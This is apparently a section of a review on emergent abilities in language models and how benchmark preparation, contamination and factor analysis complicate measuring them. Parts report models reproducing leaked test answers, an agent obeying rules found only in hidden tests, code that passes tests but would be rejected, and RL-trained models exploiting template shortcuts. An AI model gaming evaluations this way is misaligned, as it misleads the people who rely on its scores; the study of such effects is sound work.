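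The order in which a single model learns the formats supports the same conclusion. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that one model became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 training steps, at answering open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took 868,000. But individual facts did not carry over automatically between formats. Among facts the model had already learned in another format, 72% were available in multiple choice by the step the researchers expected, but only 32% in completion. The idea of a single store of knowledge that every format can reach is therefore too simple. Cloze scoring also has limits, because it doesn't show the model the answer options, which a question like "Which of these statements is false?" requires.

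### Forecasting the jump from small models

If practice makes the jump appear in smaller models, researchers might be able to use those models to predict where it will appear in larger ones. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They used the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first Llama models, each saved at many points during pretraining. Because the models all came from one series, a difference between model families could not be mistaken for a jump.

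They tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K, the common-sense test CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which requires a model to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Like Du and colleagues, they plotted scores against pretraining loss. On MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning moved the jump in scores to weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples moved it further. Models of different sizes with the same loss shifted by the same amount.

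To turn this into a forecast, they described performance as

performance = A max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where L is pretraining loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the loss at which scores start to rise after that much practice. B is the score before the rise, A is its steepness, and k, α and C are constants that describe how practice moves the jump. (The letters A, C and α have different meanings here from those in the earlier equation.) The researchers fitted all of this to the 3-billion-parameter model, which was still at or near chance without fine-tuning. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave a prediction for larger models with no fine-tuning at all.

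The predictions for the larger models had errors in loss ranging from 0.003 on CommonsenseQA to 0.064 on CoLA. Using only earlier and weaker checkpoints, they could predict the jump on MMLU from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first one to show it. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

Wei had found this kind of forecast missing from the case for smooth metrics, but it works only over a short range and depends heavily on the data. When the researchers left out the three smallest fine-tuning sets, the error on CoLA grew from 0.06 to 1.5. A small error in loss can also mean a large error in scale. Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at a loss about 0.15 below that of its largest version. They estimated that reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters instead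 of 70 billion. Nobody can check the prediction, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 that large.

Whether an ability counts as unpredictable, as Wei and colleagues' definition requires, therefore depends on how one examines the smaller models. Fine-tuning the small OpenLLaMA made it possible to predict the jump fairly accurately, while prompting alone gave no sign of it. Being able to predict the jump did not remove it, and on MMLU and CommonsenseQA it remained even when Snell and colleagues used a continuous metric based on the model's probabilities.

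### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can also prepare a model for a test. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did with addition. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier studies confused this ability with the ones they meant to measure. Based on more than 1,000 experiments, it concludes that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

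If they are right, many emergent abilities could be a single ability that shows up on many tests. A model that becomes good at following examples in its prompt might improve at arithmetic, translation and logic puzzles all at once. That would fit the shared-mechanism account well, because one procedure inside the model could cause many jumps. It would not explain why in-context learning itself improves with scale.

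The MMLU results do not fit this explanation easily. Snell and colleagues tested their OpenLLaMA models with five examples in the prompt and with none, and the jump came at about the same loss. They acknowledge that five examples may be too few to matter, but the jump did not depend on having them.

Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on many tasks phrased as requests, creates a similar confusion. A tuned model that answers without examples may have practised similar tasks during training. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with base models. It concludes that larger models get better at drawing on patterns in their pretraining data, and that there is no need to suppose a new kind of ability has emerged.

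Lu's team also said, in a statement on TU Darmstadt's website (*LLMs*, 2024), that the evidence does not support the emergence of complex thinking skills associated with specific threats. That judgement was about the models of the time. OpenAI says its models have since begun to solve open mathematical problems, and a model cannot recall a solution that nobody has found. The newer models might still solve these problems partly by following examples and combining familiar steps.

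### Repeating the test on later models

The newest of the 56 models in the main study date from June 2024. Later work has repeated the basic comparison, but with smaller models than companies now sell.

Two of the original researchers took part in a broader study. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately on each of 24 benchmarks. The models included Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. The researchers ranked the models on each benchmark before and after fine-tuning, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to have come from unequal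 preparation.

Wang and Heckel (2026), an independent group at the Technical University of Munich, used a different kind of practice in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They gave each model one question with its correct answer and rewarded it for solving that question. The model then attempted the benchmark's other questions many times without seeing the answers. For each question, they took the most common answer as the target and rewarded the attempts that matched it. The model adapted to the test with almost no outside information about which answers were correct.

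They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and to versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published results, the further-trained versions scored about 27 points higher on average than the base model. After every model received the same preparation, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the further-trained versions. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output, kept their lead.

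Some of the original gap may come from differences in testing. Wang and Heckel took the pre-practice scores from other teams' papers but measured the post-practice scores themselves. On 500 problems from MATH, a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while its reasoning-trained version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Extra practice should not normally make a model worse, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable, though the base model's 40-point gain is too large to dismiss.

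Newer base models also gained a lot on a test of medical diagnosis, which developers were less likely to have prepared them for. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters became about as accurate as human doctors.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers evidence from a larger collection of models. Among base models, more compute quite often went with a lower score. Among post-trained models, the best scores at each level of compute rose much more steadily. This fits the idea that unequal preparation obscures a fairly regular trend, although each developer chose its own post-training.

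These newer studies compare leads, rankings and best scores but do not remeasure how far practice moves a jump, so the evidence for the 17-fold shift on MMLU still comes from models from before November 2023. Zhang and colleagues also point out that some companies make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Outsiders mostly cannot run this kind of test on the strongest current systems.

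### What the practice changes in a model

Fine-tuning can do at least three things, and each would mean something different for the mechanism behind a jump. The small models' improvement after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that they had the ability all along and only needed to learn the format of the test. A small version of model A from the addition example, for instance, might fail at three-digit sums until its developer fine-tunes it.

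Before fine-tuning, the small model may have been able to add but not to reply with a bare number. The jump in untuned models would then mark the size at which they pick up the format, and would not show when they learn to add. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have created a procedure for adding that the small model lacked, and the jump would mark the size at which pretraining alone produces one. Or the small model may already have had a weak procedure that other tendencies usually overrode, and fine-tuning strengthened it.

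For MMLU, the format explanation has good support. According to Wang and Heckel, the practice set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, which are unlikely to teach law, medicine and the other subjects that MMLU covers. Training on this set also removed the newer models' lead on rewritten ARC questions. The set contains about 30 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the number used to pretrain Pythia models.

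The GSM8K result is more doubtful. The practice included 600,000 math problems with solutions, about 200 million tokens, from which a model could learn a good deal of mathematics. If the older models caught up because they had learned to solve problems, the newer models' lead may have reflected real skill that their developers had taught earlier, not just preparation for the test. Wang and Heckel also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection, so the content of the practice matters as well as the format.

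Wang and Heckel's own method fits better with strengthening an existing ability than with teaching a new one. A model that sees one correct answer and otherwise learns from its own most common answers has little chance to acquire new knowledge, but it can become more consistent at something it already gets right some of the time. The method also needs some competence to start from. When Wang and Heckel skipped the single labelled example on the medical test, one Qwen model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies.

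Learning facts may work in a similar way. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a model to match medical terms with their identifiers in a standard catalogue. The model learned all the pairs of which it had already shown some latent knowledge, and did worse on the rest. The researchers tentatively suggest that fine-tuning mainly shifted probability towards answers the model was already somewhat likely to give.

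Snell and colleagues looked for clues by limiting what fine-tuning could change. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the original parameters fixed and adds a restricted correction to the model's large grids of numbers. At rank 1, the most restricted setting, the correction to a 5,000 by 5,000 grid takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Rank-1 fine-tuning moved the jump on MMLU about as far as full fine-tuning did. They also tried prefix tuning, which leaves the parameters unchanged and trains a short series of artificial inputs to put before the question. It helped models already past the jump but did not move the jump.

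The rank-1 result suggests that small models were close to having the ability, although a small change could also supply the last missing part of a new procedure. The failure of prefix tuning is some evidence that these models needed more than a better prompt, but it is not strong evidence because the researchers had trouble training longer prefixes. They say they do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing between teaching a model an ability and bringing out one it already has, which could make the question easier to test.

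Equal practice does not make all models the same, because what a model gains from it also depends on its pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that base models that predicted ordinary text better before fine-tuning also tended to score better after it, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.78. This correlation does not show whether better pretraining gives a model a hidden skill or a better foundation for learning one during fine-tuning.

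Fine-tuning and pretraining may produce the same ability in different ways. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports an experiment with Pythia-1.4B, which could already copy from its prompt. During pretraining, one influence on such a model's answers fades before another grows. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly for 2,000 steps, the second influence grew while the first was still present. A fine-tuned small model may therefore be a poor guide to how a larger one acquired the same skill.

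The same caution applies when models from different developers reach equal scores after equal fine-tuning. If fine-tuning built the skill, the models may be alike because they were all fine-tuned the same way. If it only exposed a skill they already had, pretraining may have given them similar procedures, or different ones that work equally well. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to compare each model's internals before and after fine-tuning. In model A, for example, patching the values for a single digit before fine-tuning would show whether the model was already using them to add.

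## How far benchmarks shape the training of current models

Giving every model the same practice can cancel out unequal preparation, but it doesn't show how developers prepared their models. A known test can influence a model in at least four ways. Its questions or answers can leak into the training text. Developers can train on material that resembles the test. They can try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that produces the best scores. They can also make several versions of a finished model and release the one with the highest scores.

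### What developers have documented

Developers, including those of Qwen and Llama 3, have been fairly open about the practice material and data mixtures they use in training. OpenAI has documented benchmark leaks affecting its own models and other companies' models.

There is less evidence about how companies choose which version to release. According to *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from RLHF Book, benchmark results determine the data mixture, the training settings and which checkpoint is released. This is plausible, but a lecture is weaker evidence than a developer's own account.

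Picking the best-scoring version of a model raises the published score even if no version was trained for the test. Suppose a company tests ten versions on 1,000 questions, and each would get 70% right in the long run. Luck typically moves a score by about 1.5 points, so the best of the ten would average around 72%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the versions would tend to get the same questions right. A point or two can decide which model ranks first, but this kind of luck can't raise a score from chance level to 60%. Choosing among data mixtures can raise scores more, because models learn different things from different mixtures.

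*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that practice material and leaked questions also affect a score differently. A model that has seen three problems like those in GSM8K may still have to reason through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to apply a familiar pattern. If the test question itself was in the training text, the model may only need to remember the answer.

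Developers also choose which results to publish. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the official scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 52 benchmarks. Once a company's models did very well on a benchmark, the company tended to use that benchmark less in later announcements or drop it. The three companies also reported different sets of tests, which makes it harder to establish that an ability has appeared in all of their models.

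### Leaked answers in a coding test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected from a larger public collection in 2024. Each problem comes from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. Because the projects are public, anyone can find the original fix on the web.

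OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested whether models had memorised these fixes. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, changing its approach over as many as 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID, and included the line numbers of the change.

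OpenAI concluded that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but published no figure for the effect. Its clearest example is a problem whose hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the problem description did not explicitly specify. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the project involved, had added this setting around version 4.1.

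Faults in the tests made prior knowledge of the answers especially useful. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, such as tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix or checked features that the description left out. These faults affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so much further progress would have suggested knowledge of the answers more than better programming.

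The three models came from different companies, but all three had probably been trained on the same public code. Such a leak is a form of common ancestry as well as benchmark pressure, and it can happen even if no company prepares its model for the test.

### Test questions inside base models

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaked test questions in four base models from Chinese companies. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Base models normally continue with more questions in the same style, which is not suspicious if the questions are new. The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, matching the original wording exactly apart from capital letters and spacing. They did not count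 items that had appeared in the prompt.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the official solutions. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 80% of GSM8K. It repeated the misspelling "examble" from one programming problem. The last column of the table shows each model's average over 20 benchmarks when the researchers marked every leaked item wrong.

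| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. This is very strong evidence that ERNIE trained on test questions, but much weaker evidence of how well it would have done otherwise, because the adjustment marks leaked items wrong and ERNIE might have solved the easy ones anyway. On GSM8K, the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, yet those figures imply that it got about 86% of the remaining questions right, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Either ERNIE could solve most of these problems without having seen them, or it had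 memorised more of them than it wrote out. Qin and colleagues caution that finding no leaks doesn't prove the training text contained no test questions.

The leaks were also very uneven. The DeepSeek and Tencent models reproduced no OpenBookQA items and less than 0.1% of MMLU, but their average scores were close to Xiaomi's even before the adjustment. None of the four models reproduced any items from MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH. Word-for-word leaks are therefore a poor explanation for abilities that all four models share.

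One apparent exception is WinoGrande, a test of common sense, where every model reproduced between 12% and 15% of the items. WinoGrande pairs sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having memorised it, so Qin and colleagues did not treat these matches as evidence of a leak. Models from four companies had similar rates because of how the test was made.

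### Hidden rules in a coding agent

Later stages of training can also leave traces of a test in a model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents practical computer tasks and grades the results with hidden tests. Qin and colleagues describe a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research, which found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

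Qin and colleagues repeated part of this work. During normal attempts, K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on six. One task was to harmonise a melody for four voices in the style of Bach. The instructions gave no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests checked.

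Some of these matches may come from general knowledge, since a model trained on text about choral music could guess roughly how high a soprano sings. An automatic judge did the counting, and asking for a list of instructions may lead a model to invent some. But both versions of Kimi were given the same prompts and scored by the same judge, so the difference between them is more informative than either count alone. The results on the edited tasks are the hardest to explain by general knowledge, because a model that had not learned the old rule would have no basis for following it instead of the new one.

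### Why a drop on altered questions is hard to interpret

Another way to look for benchmark pressure is to change a familiar test and see whether scores fall. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote them from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned, which limits the risk of leaks. For MaxxBench, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match.

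Qin and colleagues reran the comparison on two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They take these drops to suggest that the models had overfitted, learning the particular tasks better than the general skill.

The altered tasks may also have been harder. An extra requirement gives a model another chance to make a mistake, even if it has never seen the original task. To separate the effects of difficulty and familiarity, researchers need a matched control, such as an equally capable model that could not have seen or practised for the original tasks. In this invented example, both models attempt both versions.

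| | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that may know the originals | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| Equally capable model that can't know them | 78% | 68% | 10 points |

The second model's drop of 10 points must come from harder tasks, so the other model's additional 6-point drop is a reasonable estimate of how much familiarity had raised its score. The two models have to be about equally capable, because harder tasks may lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Human programmers who have seen neither version could also serve as the comparison. Better still, the test's creators could write two versions of every task and toss a coin to decide which one to publish.

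Qin and colleagues' comparison had no such control. The two models' drops, 13.3 and 15.8 points, were similar, which would be expected if the altered tasks were harder or if both models were equally familiar with the originals. With only 89 tasks, the 2.5-point difference is too small to favour either explanation. Nwadike and colleagues point to a cleaner design for GSM8K, in which researchers replace the fixed questions with many controlled variants. Changing only the names and numbers in a word problem, for instance, changes its difficulty less.

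METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the related question of whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified is good enough to use. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. As a control, they also reviewed human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, without knowing who or what had written each one, and approved only 68% of them.

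METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's fixes, for example, that would count as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. Even after the adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark. Some of the rejected fixes had not solved the underlying problem. The models may have become good specifically at passing tests, or the tests may just be incomplete.

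### New benchmarks and how quickly models catch up

Scores often drop sharply on a new benchmark. Deveci and Ataman found that at least one model from the three companies had reached 80% on 27 of the 52 benchmarks they studied. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. They argue that the drop could come from harder questions or from contamination that had inflated scores on the older benchmarks.

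People create new benchmarks largely because models have mastered the old ones, and few would bother to publish a test that current models already pass. The unsolved benchmarks would therefore be recent even if no test question had ever leaked, so their age alone can't show that questions leaked.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which introduces a successor to SWE-bench Verified, reports that the best models scored about 23% on its public tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Scale Labs chose public projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial models, and also obtained private code. But it chose longer and more varied tasks as well, so the drop of nearly 50 points reflects both less exposure to the code and harder tasks, in unknown proportions.

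According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score by any model on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's earlier search for leaks had found far fewer on this benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole rise to memorised answers, although the search came before the latest of these models.

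The rise is also an imperfect measure of skill, because OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and experienced engineers found faults in 34.1%. Some tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. A model that solved every sound task and every task with lenient tests would score only about 77% by the first count, or 75% by the second. A score of 80.3% must therefore include some tasks with other faults, such as tests that required something the description had left out. A model could pass these by correctly guessing a project's conventions, so the score isn't proof of a leak.

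### When training teaches only the test

Unlike observational studies, experiments can show what a model would have been like without preparation for benchmarks, because the researchers control the training. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a model on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In a typical question, someone leaves a room before another person moves an object, and the model has to say where the first person will look for it.

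The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewarded it mainly for correct answers. The researchers used three collections of questions, with 900 training examples from each, and trained a separate model on each of the seven possible combinations. They kept a fourth collection, OpenToM, out of training.

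Scores rose sharply on the tasks the models had trained on. On FANToM, which asks about beliefs in everyday conversations, the model trained on that collection alone went from 27.0% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, the original model scored 59.2%, and the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. The improvement did not even carry over to a different kind of question about the same FANToM conversations. When asked to list the characters who knew something, the model trained on FANToM alone scored 40.9%, slightly below the original model's 43.0%.

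HiToM, another of the collections, has questions at several levels. A first-order question asks what Anna believes, and a second-order question asks what Anna thinks Ben believes. A fourth-order question requires the reader to track four nested beliefs. The table gives accuracy at each level after different kinds of training.

| Questions used in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
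|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First, second and third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model in the last row did best, at 94.2%, on the hardest questions, which it had never practised. That score does not by itself establish a general ability, because a model that was keeping track of beliefs should find four nested beliefs harder than one. The training on fourth-order questions also cut its first-order score almost in half. Sarangi and Salam think the models exploited patterns in the stories, which a computer had generated from templates, but they did not identify the pattern. It might simply be that the object's first location is usually the right answer to deeply nested questions.

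If two companies trained on these stories, both models might suddenly seem to understand fourth-order beliefs. The same templates could teach both models the same shortcut, in which case benchmark pressure would have produced a shared mechanism, but not the one the test is supposed to measure.

The experiment used one small model and fairly little training data, so it doesn't show that all reinforcement learning is this narrow. Sarangi and Salam cite work in which training on logic puzzles also improved a model's mathematics. They suggest that social reasoning is more ambiguous than logic, which may make social reasoning tests easier to exploit.

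### Problems without an answer key

OpenAI's newer models have begun to solve open mathematical problems, and recall can't explain these solutions. Mathematicians or a proof-checking program can judge them without an answer key by examining each step of a proof.

This success on open problems is strong evidence that some abilities extend well beyond the questions in any benchmark, though benchmarks may still have helped produce them. Practice on competition problems with known answers could have taught a model ways of reasoning that it later used on open ones. Training for a test can also produce a narrow skill, as the theory-of-mind experiment shows.

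A solved problem is also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, because companies have good reason to announce a solution and less reason to list the problems their models failed to solve. To estimate a success rate, researchers need a set of tasks chosen in advance, preferably with no published solutions. DeepSWE comes fairly close, since Datacurve wrote its tasks from scratch. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 68% of its attempts on the altered versions, which it could not have passed with memorised solutions to the original tasks alone. Familiarity may have inflated its score on the originals, but the model could clearly do a good deal of new work.

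None of these successes shows how a model reached its answer. Models A and B from the addition example could both correctly add two 30-digit numbers that nobody has added before, with one working column by column and the other in blocks of three digits.

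## What correlated benchmark scores can and cannot show

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared scores on eight benchmarks, covering common sense, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. All 28 pairs of benchmarks had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.82. (A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.)

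Psychologists see the same pattern of positive correlations in human intelligence tests and call it a positive manifold. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a single underlying quantity, a general factor, explained it. For language models, a general factor is one number per model, calculated from the benchmark scores, that accounts for much of the correlation among them.

A strong general factor does not show that the models work alike inside, because correlations depend entirely on differences between models. If every model had the same circuit for addition and it worked equally well in all of them, their addition scores would not vary, and the circuit would have no effect on the correlations.

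### Shared variance and total variance

One of the two main ways researchers summarise correlated benchmark scores is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Researchers report the share of the total variance that this component accounts for. The total includes variation specific to one test, such as trouble with a confusing instruction.

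Factor analysis tries to set that peculiar variation aside. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as

B = LF + E

where B holds the scores, F holds each model's value on each factor, and L holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. E is the part of the scores that belongs to one test alone, including measurement error. Principal component analysis in effect assumes that E is zero.

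The same scores can therefore give different percentages. Suppose there are five tests, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.6. The first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 68%, of the total variance. A single factor with a loading of about 0.77 on each test explains all the correlations, so it accounts for 100% of the shared variance, but only 60% of the total variance (the loading squared). With 20 tests and the same correlations, the first component's share would fall to 62%.

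### Why the published figures differ

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), an early study, attributed about 66% of the variance in 12 tests to a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) put the figure at 75% for ten widely used benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) combined academic tests with economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, and calculated both kinds of percentage.

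| Study | Models | Tests | Largest component or factor | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Total variance (factor analysis) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Total variance (factor analysis) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Total variance (principal components) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | Total variance (principal components) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | Shared variance (three factors) |
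| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Shared variance (five factors) |

The 75% and 74.5% are shares of different things, so they can't be compared directly, even though both studies used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhu also had to extract three factors to get the 74.5%, although the standard statistical check supported only one. A single factor would have accounted for 100% of the shared variance by definition.

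The choice of models also matters, because a wide range of quality tends to raise every correlation. Krakauer's 19 models run from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Among those released between April and September 2024, the first component accounted for 77% instead of 90%, though there were only seven such models.

Near-copies of models can also distort the result. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Zhu counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries. Keeping one entry per model raised the main factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%.

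For these reasons, the rise from 66% to 90% is not evidence that models became more general. Comparisons with people are also unreliable. A general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, but unlike people, the models in Kearns's sample differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred.

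Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found no single dominant factor when they analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They settled on three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and the largest accounted for only 33% of the shared variance. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, which they attributed to the small sample.

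### How unrelated skills come to correlate

In this invented example, one developer trains four models with increasing amounts of compute and tests them on translation and chess puzzles.

| Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | Translation | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 20 | 30 |
| 10²² | 40 | 45 |
| 10²³ | 60 | 60 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 75 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points in translation and 15 in chess. The correlation between the two scores is exactly 1, and a single component accounts for all the variance. Yet the models might translate with one set of attention heads and solve chess puzzles with an entirely different set. The four models might also differ from each other in how they do either task.

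Test preparation can produce the same pattern without any difference in compute. Suppose four equally large models take multiple-choice tests in law and chemistry, and their scores on the two tests start out uncorrelated. The developers of models 1 and 4 then add multiple-choice practice, which raises each model's law and chemistry scores by 20 points.

| Model | Law, before | Chemistry, before | Law, after | Chemistry, after |
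|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (practised) | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 (practised) | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |

The correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, although nobody has learned any law or chemistry.

Preparation can also weaken correlations if one developer concentrates on mathematics and another on law. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models equal preparation, the rankings on different benchmarks agreed more than before. If unequal preparation were the main reason that scores correlate, equalizing it should have reduced the agreement. Scale and the quality of pretraining are more likely to account for most of the correlation.

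### One general ability or many small ones

Long before language models, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains his idea that each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, which he called bonds. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

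Suppose there are 100 independent small abilities, and each test depends equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Five such tests give the same correlations as the earlier example, and factor analysis would attribute all the shared variance to one general factor.

This objection fits benchmarks well. GSM8K requires a model to read English, keep track of quantities, calculate and give the answer in a usable form. MMLU also requires reading, along with factual knowledge and the ability to choose a lettered answer. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one ability, so some overlap is probably unavoidable.

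If Thomson's account is right for language models, a model reuses some internal machinery across tasks, but no single part of it produces good performance on all of them. The general factor would then summarise the scores without causing them, as a price index summarises prices. Scores alone cannot show whether this account is right or whether each model relies on one powerful general procedure. Either account could be true of every model even if no two models had the same machinery.

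Krakauer looked for more specific abilities by removing the first component from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models trade one skill off against another. But removing the first component itself produces negative correlations. That component weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model above zero on some tests must be below zero on others. If the remainders vary equally across the five tests, the average correlation would be −0.25 even without a trade-off.

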